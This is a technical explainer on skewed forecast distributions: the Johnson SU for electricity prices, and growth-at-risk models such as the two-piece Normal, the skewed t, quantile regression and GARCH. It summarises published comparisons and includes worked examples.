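The Johnson SU distribution is based on the inverse hyperbolic sine, as the log-normal is on the logarithm. A variable $Y$ follows it if

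$$Z = \gamma + \delta \operatorname{asinh}\left(\frac{Y-\xi}{\lambda}\right)$$

is standard Normal. Solving for $Y$ gives the quantile at level $\tau$, where $z_\tau$ is the standard Normal quantile:

$$q_\tau = \xi + \lambda \sinh\left(\frac{z_\tau-\gamma}{\delta}\right).$$

The location $\xi$ shifts the distribution and the scale $\lambda$ stretches it. A smaller $\delta$ makes the tails heavier. The sign of $\gamma$ sets the direction of the skew, with positive values lengthening the lower tail. If a forecaster transforms prices with fixed $a$ and $b$, forecasts a Normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ for the transformed price, and transforms back, the result is a Johnson SU forecast with $\xi=a$, $\lambda=b$, $\gamma=-m/s$ and $\delta=1/s$.

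Take a sunny Sunday afternoon with $\xi=60$, $\lambda=40$, $\gamma=0.75$ and $\delta=1.5$, in euros per MWh.

| Level | $z_\tau$ | $(z_\tau-\gamma)/\delta$ | Hyperbolic sine | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | −1.96 | −1.81 | −2.96 | −58.5 |
| 0.25 | −0.67 | −0.95 | −1.10 | 16.0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.52 | 39.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 58.0 |
| 0.975 | 1.96 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 95.9 |

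The Johnson SU forecast's 95% interval extends €98 below the median but only €57 above it. Its mean is €34.0, its standard deviation €39.1 and its skewness −1.4. A Normal forecast with the same mean and standard deviation has a 95% interval from −€42.6 to €110.5. If prices follow the Johnson SU, the Normal interval covers 95.1% of them, but 4.0% fall below it and only 1.0% above. The Normal forecast gives a negative price a 19% chance, compared with 15% under the Johnson SU, but it greatly understates the chance of extremely negative prices. The chance of a price below −€250 is one in 2,600 under the Johnson SU and less than one in a trillion under the Normal.

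### Price limits

Auction rules set a minimum and a maximum electricity price, but both are far from typical prices. The Normal and Johnson SU distributions both give some probability to prices outside these limits. If the lower limit is −€500, the forecast in the example gives a 1 in 94,000 probability of a price below it, which is negligible for most purposes.

On a day of extreme surplus, the share could be much larger. If supply still exceeds demand at the lowest allowed price, the auction price is exactly that limit. The price distribution should then have a point mass at the limit, as rainfall has at zero, and censoring the forecast there would produce one. A transformation that sends both limits to infinity would fail in these hours. Exchanges can also change their limits. If an exchange widens them, a forecast that uses the old limits would assign zero probability to prices that are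 now possible.

### Normal and Johnson SU networks on German prices

In *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting*, Marcjasz, Narajewski and colleagues (2022) tested how much the Johnson SU distribution's two extra parameters improve forecasts over the Normal. One network predicted a Normal distribution for the price in each of the next day's 24 hours, and another predicted a Johnson SU. Both had two hidden layers and the same candidate inputs, including recent prices, fuel prices, and forecasts of demand and renewable output. The researchers trained both on the log score, retrained them daily on the latest four years of data, and tested them on 554 days from June 2019 to December 2020. They repeated the search for each network's settings four times and averaged the four resulting forecasts.

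The competing quantile-based methods used *quantile regression averaging*, which fits each of 99 quantiles as a weighted sum of several single-number forecasts by minimising the pinball loss over the last 182 days. These forecasts came from a linear model or a neural network. A naive method took the price from the day or week before and added randomly chosen past errors.

The last two columns show how many of the 24 hours of the day passed the *Kupiec test*. An hour passes if the share of outcomes inside its intervals is statistically compatible with the stated probability.

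| Forecast | Average pinball loss (€/MWh) | 50% intervals: hours passed | 90% intervals: hours passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, past errors | 3.585 | 21 | 23 |
| Linear model, quantile regression | 1.575 | 10 | 8 |
| Network, quantile regression | 1.399 | 6 | 10 |
| Network, Normal | 1.348 | 13 | 20 |
| Network, Johnson SU | 1.299 | 14 | 13 |

Marcjasz and colleagues call the pinball losses CRPS, but Lipiecki and Weron (2026) point out in *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* that the true CRPS is twice as large. The factor of two doesn't change the ranking of the methods. The Johnson SU network had a 3.6% lower loss than the Normal network and was significantly better than every other method by the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares daily losses.

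The gain is small compared with other sources of variation. Four searches for a network's settings led to scores that differed by up to 10%, although all four had looked equally good on earlier data. The Normal network also passed the 90% coverage test in seven more hours. The naive method had the best coverage but by far the worst pinball loss.

In *On-line conformalized neural networks ensembles for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices*, Brusaferri, Ballarino and colleagues (2024) report the actual coverage of similar networks over the same German test period. Unlike a pass count, these figures show how far coverage was off and in which direction. They also corrected the intervals with a conformal method that adjusts the lower and upper ends separately after each hit or miss.

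| Forecast | Coverage of 80% interval | Coverage of 60% interval | 80% interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 78% | 60% | 18.07 |
| Johnson SU | 74% | 54% | 17.52 |
| Separate quantiles | 75% | 54% | 17.71 |
| Symmetric conformal | 79% | 59% | 20.27 |
| Normal, corrected | 81% | 61% | 17.98 |
| Johnson SU, corrected | 80% | 60% | 17.18 |
| Separate quantiles, corrected | 80% | 60% | 17.45 |

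Before correction, the Normal intervals had better coverage but a worse score. The corrected rows compare the shapes more fairly because their coverage is almost equal. In those rows, the Johnson SU's interval score was 4.4% better than the Normal's and 1.5% better than the distribution-free quantiles'. In northern Italy, the Johnson SU's corrected score (22.07) was better than the Normal's (22.21) but worse than the quantiles' (21.79).

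### Distribution-free forecasts in calmer and wilder markets

The 2019–2020 test ended before the energy crisis. In a paper revised in July 2025, Hanus and Baruník extended the test to the end of 2023 and added a distribution-free network. For each hour, their network gives the probability that the price will be below each of 31 thresholds set at quantiles of past prices. The table shows the average pinball loss.

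| Forecast | 2019–20 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson SU network | 1.329 | 5.691 | 13.521 | 5.260 |
| Distribution-free network | 1.374 | 5.551 | 13.475 | 5.240 |
| Linear model, quantile regression | 1.352 | 4.189 | 10.651 | 4.422 |

How quickly a method adapted mattered much more than the shape of its forecast. The two networks' losses were never more than about 3% apart, but from 2021 onwards the linear method's loss was 16–26% lower than the Johnson SU network's. The linear method could adapt quickly when gas prices soared because its quantile regression used only the last six months of data, and two of the four linear forecasts it took as inputs used 12 weeks or less. The networks learned from four years of data, and the Johnson SU network still used settings chosen on prices up to 2018.

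Lipiecki and Weron retuned the Johnson SU network every year and compared it with newer methods in three countries from 2021 to 2025. These methods included TabPFN-3, a general-purpose model that assigns probabilities to bins, and Chronos-2, which outputs quantiles. The table gives the true CRPS.

| Forecast | Germany | Poland | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 9.15 | 9.61 | 8.15 |
| Johnson SU network | 10.70 | 10.96 | 9.30 |
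| Chronos-2 | 11.80 | 10.74 | 9.46 |
| Linear model, conformal | 12.23 | 11.44 | 10.06 |

TabPFN-3's CRPS was 12–14% lower than the Johnson SU network's, a significant difference in all three countries. Most of the improvement probably comes from better central forecasts, since TabPFN-3's mean absolute error in Germany was also 14% lower.

Lipiecki and Weron then used the forecasts to trade with a battery, buying power in one hour and selling it in a later one. The trader sets the highest buying price and the lowest selling price from forecast quantiles. With cautious limits, at the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles, the Johnson SU network earned the most in every country, including €86,123 in Germany against €80,768 for TabPFN-3. With no price limits on the orders, TabPFN-3 earned slightly more. Trading profit is not a proper score, and Lipiecki and Weron did not test a Normal forecast.

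The methods differed more during price spikes. Agrawal and O'Sullivan tested 90% intervals on a full year of British prices. A quantile regression forest and a recurrent neural network had CRPS values 4.4% apart, which was not a significant difference. In hours with prices above £200, the forest's intervals contained 71% of outcomes and the network's contained 12%. A linear benchmark covered 89.3% of all hours, almost exactly the target, but only 6% of those above £200. Conformal correction raised the network's coverage in those high-price hours to only 19%, because it moved the interval by the same amount in every hour. Combining the forest, the network and the linear model by quantile regression averaging covered 65% of those hours without widening the intervals on average.

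Even a perfect forecast can do badly on hours selected for their high prices. In 2025, British prices were above £200 in only 52 hours (0.6%). If nothing known in advance distinguished one hour from another, a perfect central 90% interval would leave out the top 5% of prices and so contain none of those hours. The forest's intervals contained 71% of them, which suggests that many spikes were partly predictable. But a forest reuses past prices, so like the isotonic rainfall forecasts, it cannot forecast a new record high or low.

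## Economic growth: skewed forecasts or changing variance

Economic growth has no nearby bound, so the main doubt about a Normal forecast's shape is whether it should be skewed. US growth has had a somewhat longer tail on the low side, because recessions are rare but can be deep. But as with temperature, a skewed record doesn't mean that each forecast should be skewed.

### Fan charts and the two-piece Normal

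A fan chart shows a forecast as shaded bands that widen with the horizon. The Bank of England pioneered them in the 1990s, and many central banks now publish them. *Capturing Macroeconomic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* (Carriero, Clark and Marcellino, 2020) explains that the Bank's inflation charts use a *two-piece Normal* distribution, whose asymmetry reflects the judgement of its Monetary Policy Committee.

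The two-piece Normal joins halves of two Normal curves at their common peak, the mode $m$:

$$f(y)=\frac{2}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(s_1+s_2)}\,\exp\left(-\frac{(y-m)^2}{2s^2}\right), \qquad s=\begin{cases} s_1 & y\le m\\ s_2 & y>m.\end{cases}$$

The probability of an outcome below the mode is $s_1/(s_1+s_2)$, and the mean is $m+\sqrt{2/\pi}\,(s_2-s_1)$. A committee can therefore set the skew by deciding how far the mean should lie from the mode. If its most likely growth rate is 2% but it thinks a slump is more likely than a boom, it might place the mean 0.8 percentage points below the mode, which requires $s_1$ to exceed $s_2$ by about 1 point.

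With $s_1=2$ and $s_2=1$, two thirds of the probability lies below 2%, and the skewness is −0.50. The 90% interval runs from −1.6% to 3.4%. A Normal forecast with the same mean and standard deviation has a 90% interval from −1.3% to 3.7%. Under the skewed distribution, 6.4% of outcomes would fall below that Normal interval and 2.8% above it.

### Growth-at-risk and the skewed t

Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019), in *Vulnerable Growth*, estimated the asymmetry of US growth from data. Their first step is quantile regression. For each level $\tau$, the forecast quantile is

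$$Q_\tau = a_\tau + b_\tau\,g_t + c_\tau\,F_t ,$$

where $g_t$ is current growth and $F_t$ is the Chicago Fed's National Financial Conditions Index, which rises when borrowing becomes harder or markets more nervous. Minimising the pinball loss separately at each level gives the coefficients, so financial conditions can move the lower quantiles without moving the upper ones.

The second step turns the quantiles at 5%, 25%, 75% and 95% into a full distribution by fitting a *skewed t*, with density

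$$f(y)=\frac{2}{\sigma}\,t_\nu(z)\,T_{\nu+1}\!\left(\alpha z\sqrt{\frac{\nu+1}{\nu+z^2}}\right), \qquad z=\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $t_\nu$ is the density of Student's t distribution, and $T_{\nu+1}$ is a cumulative distribution function that raises one side of the curve and lowers the other. A negative $\alpha$ lengthens the lower tail, and a smaller $\nu$ makes both tails heavier. With $\alpha=0$ and a very large $\nu$, the distribution is Normal. Like the Johnson SU used for electricity prices, it has four parameters, so it can fit four quantiles closely, and any errors in those quantiles largely carry over to the fitted curve.

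When financial conditions worsened, the lower quantiles of growth fell, while the upper quantiles stayed stable. In *The Term Structure of Growth-at-Risk*, Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues (2018) define *growth-at-risk* as the 5% quantile of growth. They found that it responded more to financial conditions than the median or upper quantiles did in 11 advanced economies.

An early version of the US study, *Vulnerable Growth* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2016), concluded in its abstract that worsening conditions lead to "a highly skewed distribution". The published abstract omits that phrase and describes a lower mean and higher volatility, but the article still associates recessions with left-skewed distributions.

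### How symmetric forecasts produce a skewed record

A lower mean and a higher volatility are enough to produce the pattern in the quantiles. Carriero and colleagues give an example of a forecast that is Normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in one quarter, and mean −2 and standard deviation 2 in the next. The 5% quantile falls from −1.65 to −5.29, but the 95% quantile falls only from 1.65 to 1.29.

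The 95% quantile of a Normal forecast is $\mu+1.645\sigma$, so it does not change if the mean falls by 1.645 times the rise in the standard deviation. The 5% quantile then falls by twice as much as the mean. A stable upper quantile and a falling lower one therefore do not by themselves show that a forecast is skewed. The median distinguishes a skewed forecast from a symmetric one, because in a symmetric forecast it lies halfway between the 5% and 95% quantiles.

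Suppose that half of all quarters are good, with growth Normal around 3% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and half are bad, with growth Normal around 0% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

| Quarters | Mean | Standard deviation | 5% quantile | 95% quantile | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3 | 1 | 1.36 | 4.64 | 0 |
| Bad | 0 | 3 | −4.93 | 4.93 | 0 |
| All | 1.5 | 2.69 | −3.84 | 4.72 | −0.92 |

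The pooled record is strongly skewed, although neither part is. If each quarter's forecast is symmetric with mean $M$ and variance $V$, the third central moment of the whole record is

$$E\big[(M-E[M])^3\big]+3\,\mathrm{Cov}(M,V).$$

The first term is zero here because the two means lie equally far from 1.5. The covariance of mean and variance is −6, so the third moment is −18. Dividing by $2.69^3$ gives a skewness of −0.92. If the two variances were equal, the skewness would be zero.

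A forecaster who used one Normal distribution for every quarter, with the correct overall mean and standard deviation, would have a 90% interval from −2.9% to 5.9%. This interval would cover 90.5% of outcomes, but 8.2% would fall below it and only 1.3% above. A skewed distribution would correct this imbalance on average. Recognising the bad quarters in advance would be much more useful, because the forecaster could then give a narrow interval in good quarters and a wide one in bad ones.

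### Dividing the errors by their changing spread

If the changing-variance explanation is right, the skewness should disappear when each forecast error is divided by the standard deviation for that quarter. Carriero and colleagues did this with a *Bayesian vector autoregression*, which predicts each variable from recent values of all the variables and uses a prior to pull most coefficients towards zero, reducing noise. Their five variables were growth, unemployment, inflation, the central bank's interest rate and the financial conditions index. The variance of each variable's errors could change every quarter.

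The table covers 1972 to mid-2018. *Kurtosis* measures the weight of the tails and is 3 for a Normal distribution. A test statistic for skewness beyond ±1.96 would be significant at the 5% level.

| US growth | Skewness | Test statistic | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | −0.36 | −0.87 | 5.5 |
| Model errors | 0.24 | 0.41 | 6.5 |
| Model errors ÷ changing standard deviation | 0.13 | 0.66 | 3.0 |

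The rescaled errors have almost exactly the kurtosis of a Normal distribution and no significant skewness. This supports the changing-variance explanation, although the standard deviations are estimated from the whole sample, including the errors themselves, which helps make the rescaled errors look Normal. The rescaled errors for unemployment, however, are significantly skewed.

### Symmetric models against quantile regression

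Carriero and colleagues then compared three models for forecasting US growth one quarter and four quarters ahead. The first was the quantile regression from *Vulnerable Growth*. The second was the vector autoregression with changing variance, which gives symmetric forecasts for the next quarter. The third added a common measure of uncertainty that affects both the mean and the variance, so its forecasts can be skewed even one quarter ahead.

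The table gives results for 1985–2018 with coefficients estimated on the full sample.

| Forecast | Below 5% quantile, one quarter | Below 5% quantile, four quarters | Pinball loss at 5%, one quarter | Pinball loss at 5%, four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | 6.7% | 6.9% | 0.225 | 0.166 |
| Changing variance | 3.0% | 6.9% | 0.221 | 0.179 |
| Changing variance, skew allowed | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.214 | 0.177 |

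None of the differences in pinball loss was significant. The difference in coverage amounts to only five of the 134 forecasts for the next quarter. A miss rate of 6.7% is nine misses and 3.0% is four, while the expected number is between six and seven.

The result was similar when the team used only the data available at the time of each forecast. The three methods did not differ significantly in the lower tail, and the model that allowed skew had a significantly better log score than quantile regression for forecasts one quarter ahead. Skewness probably does not explain that advantage, because a test at the 5% level rejected symmetry for only 4% of this model's one-quarter growth forecasts, about as many as expected by chance.

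The asymmetry in risk was also weaker in these tests. Carriero and colleagues measured downside risk as average growth in the worst 5% of the forecast distribution, and upside risk as the average in the best 5%. With coefficients estimated from the full sample, downside risk four quarters ahead varied 1.5 times as much as upside risk under quantile regression and 1.9 times as much under the symmetric model. With coefficients estimated only from past data, the ratios fell to 1.2 and 0.9.

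The quantile regression results depended heavily on the choice of financial indicator. When the team replaced the conditions index with a measure of turbulence in bank shares, the regression's estimate of average growth in the worst 5% of cases fell below −30% at one point. Its 95% quantile also dropped below its 75% quantile in two periods, which is impossible in any distribution. With turbulence as the indicator, the vector autoregressions had a pinball loss about 30% lower than that of quantile regression.

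### Which features of the distribution are predictable

In *When Is Growth at Risk?*, Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020) doubt that the data contain much information about changes in variance either. They fitted a skewed t distribution to US growth from 1975 to 2019 and let its location, scale and skew depend on past growth and two indexes. One index summarised a large set of economic and financial series. The other contained only the financial information that the first left out.

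They could estimate the mean of next quarter's growth fairly precisely, but not the standard deviation, skewness or kurtosis. The estimated probability of a recession varied a lot, almost entirely because the mean changed. In tests on later data, starting in 1984, adding the financial index barely changed the forecasts' scores one quarter ahead and improved them very slightly four quarters ahead. None of the versions gave useful warning of the 2008 recession.

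The US data did not establish the direction of the skew, because a low mean with positive skewness and a high mean with negative skewness fitted them almost equally well. When Plagborg-Møller and colleagues left out the erratic late 1970s, only the fit with negative skewness remained. They also estimated the average skew in 11 countries and found it negative in five, including the United States and Germany, and positive in six, including Britain and Italy.

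In a published comment on the paper, the economist Mark Gertler pointed out that its test was strict, because the financial index includes only information that economic data do not already contain. A weak result therefore doesn't mean that financial conditions are unimportant. He also noted that credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, jump sharply before crises but never fall as sharply. If a big jump predicts a big drop in mean growth, the means are skewed. This skew is the first term in the formula above, and it too can produce a skewed record from symmetric forecasts.

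The pandemic provided some evidence that financial indicators help in forecasting growth. By 1 April 2020, the forecast that used financial data had shifted towards lower growth, while the forecast without such data had hardly moved. But neither came close to predicting the size of the fall.

### Volatility models in 24 countries

A *GARCH* model needs no financial indicators. It updates the variance of the forecast error from the latest error $e_t$:

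$$\sigma_{t+1}^2=\omega+a\,e_t^2+b\,\sigma_t^2 .$$

Suppose $\omega$ is 0.4, $a$ is 0.3, $b$ is 0.6, and the current standard deviation is 2. If growth is 6 points below the forecast, the next standard deviation is 3.7. Suppose the bad quarter also lowers the next mean from 2% to 0.2%. With Normal errors, the 5% quantile then falls from −1.3% to −5.9%, while the 95% quantile rises only from 5.3% to 6.3%. A surprise 6 points above the forecast would widen the distribution just as much, so downturns differ from upturns in this model only through their effect on the mean.

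Brownlees and Souza (2021), in *Backtesting global Growth-at-Risk*, compared GARCH models with quantile regressions on later data from 24 OECD countries. The regressions used several proposed indicators of risk, including the financial conditions index. The two approaches performed similarly, and if anything the GARCH models were more accurate. A forecaster can therefore match the accuracy of growth-at-risk regressions without a separate equation for each quantile.

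*Comparison of Models for Growth-at-Risk Forecasting* reached a different result for the United States alone. At the 5% and 10% levels, GARCH-type models did worse than quantile regression and quantile random forests, which did equally well. A single country has few quarters in its lower tail, so one or two recessions can decide such a comparison. The 24 countries provide more evidence, but less than 24 times as much, because their recessions often coincide.

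The strongest evidence for skewed forecasts comes from models that let the skew change over time. Carriero and colleagues cite one whose forecasts became negatively skewed before and during recessions, after financial conditions had tightened. The method is still in use. *Transmission Growth-at-Risk* (Ma, Stebunovs and Temesvary, 2026), which the Federal Reserve published in July 2026, examines how financial weaknesses abroad affect the outlook for US growth. But continued use doesn't settle whether the risk comes from the skew or from the mean and variance.

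### Intervals for a calendar year's growth

Most published growth forecasts are for a particular calendar year and become more accurate as that year progresses. Krüger and Plett, who model the errors of such forecasts, compared three ways to build an 80% interval.

The Normal version assumes that the standard deviation of the errors rises along an S-shaped curve with the number of weeks left. The symmetric version assumes that positive and negative errors are equally likely and estimates their size with the isotonic regression used for rainfall. The flexible version allows skewness and assumes little more than that errors are more spread out at longer horizons. For the United States, Krüger and Plett also tested the probabilities that professional forecasters stated in a survey. They left each test year out of the data used for fitting.

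| Interval | German growth: coverage | German growth: interval score | US growth: coverage | US growth: interval score | US inflation: coverage | US inflation: interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79% | 5.81 | 77% | 4.11 | 78% | 2.65 |
| Symmetric | 79% | 5.92 | 79% | 4.06 | 79% | 2.67 |
| Flexible | 78% | 6.35 | 75% | 4.10 | 72% | 2.77 |
| Forecasters' own | – | – | 86% | 4.48 | 86% | 3.35 |

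Compared with the Normal version, allowing skewness worsened the interval score by 9% for German growth and 5% for US inflation, and made almost no difference for US growth. The forecasters' own intervals were too wide, especially at short horizons.

The forecast horizon mattered far more than the shape of the distribution. In mid-September, the symmetric method's interval for German growth extends 0.34 points either side of the forecast for the current year and 2.01 points either side for the next.

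These results do not show that the errors are symmetric, because a flexible method also loses accuracy when it has too little data. Krüger and Plett confirmed this in a simulation with Normal errors. With 500 errors from 30 years, the flexible version scored 5% worse than the Normal one, and with 500 errors from 60 years it scored 4% worse. The German data contain 1,307 forecasts but cover only 32 years, and forecasts for the same year tend to miss in the same direction. For example, almost every forecast for 2020 made before mid-March was far too high.

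### How many years it takes to detect skewness

For $n$ independent Normal outcomes, the standard error of the sample skewness is about $\sqrt{6/n}$, which is 0.18 for the 186 quarters in Carriero and colleagues' data. The test statistic in their results implies a standard error of 0.42 for raw growth, more than twice the Normal value, because growth has heavy tails and neighbouring quarters are related. The standard error for the rescaled errors is 0.19.

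The table gives rough estimates, based on these standard errors, of how long a quarterly record a test would need to have an 80% chance of detecting a constant skewness at the 5% significance level.

| Data | True skewness −0.5 | True skewness −0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Normal errors | 47 years | 190 years |
| Growth errors ÷ changing standard deviation | 55 years | 220 years |
| Raw growth | 260 years | 1,030 years |

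Counting misses is even less efficient. In the two-piece example, with a skewness of −0.5, outcomes fall below the Normal interval 6.4% of the time instead of 5%. Detecting that difference from the lower misses alone would take about 500 years of data.

Quantile regression also needs long records. Carriero and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that standard methods become unreliable when $\tau T/k$ is below 15 to 20, where $T$ is the number of observations and $k$ the number of coefficients. With a 5% quantile ($\tau = 0.05$), three coefficients and 40 years of quarterly data, the value is 2.7, and reaching 15 would take 225 years of data.

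If the estimated variances are about right, US growth forecasts since 1972 did not need a strong, constant negative skew. An approximate 95% interval for the skewness of the rescaled errors runs from −0.25 to 0.51. The interval for raw growth is wider, from −1.19 to 0.46, and includes both zero and the −0.92 of the good-and-bad-quarters example. A skew that appears only in downturns is much harder to rule out. If one quarter in five were a downturn, detecting a skewness of −0.5 in those quarters would take about 275 years of data, even after rescaling.
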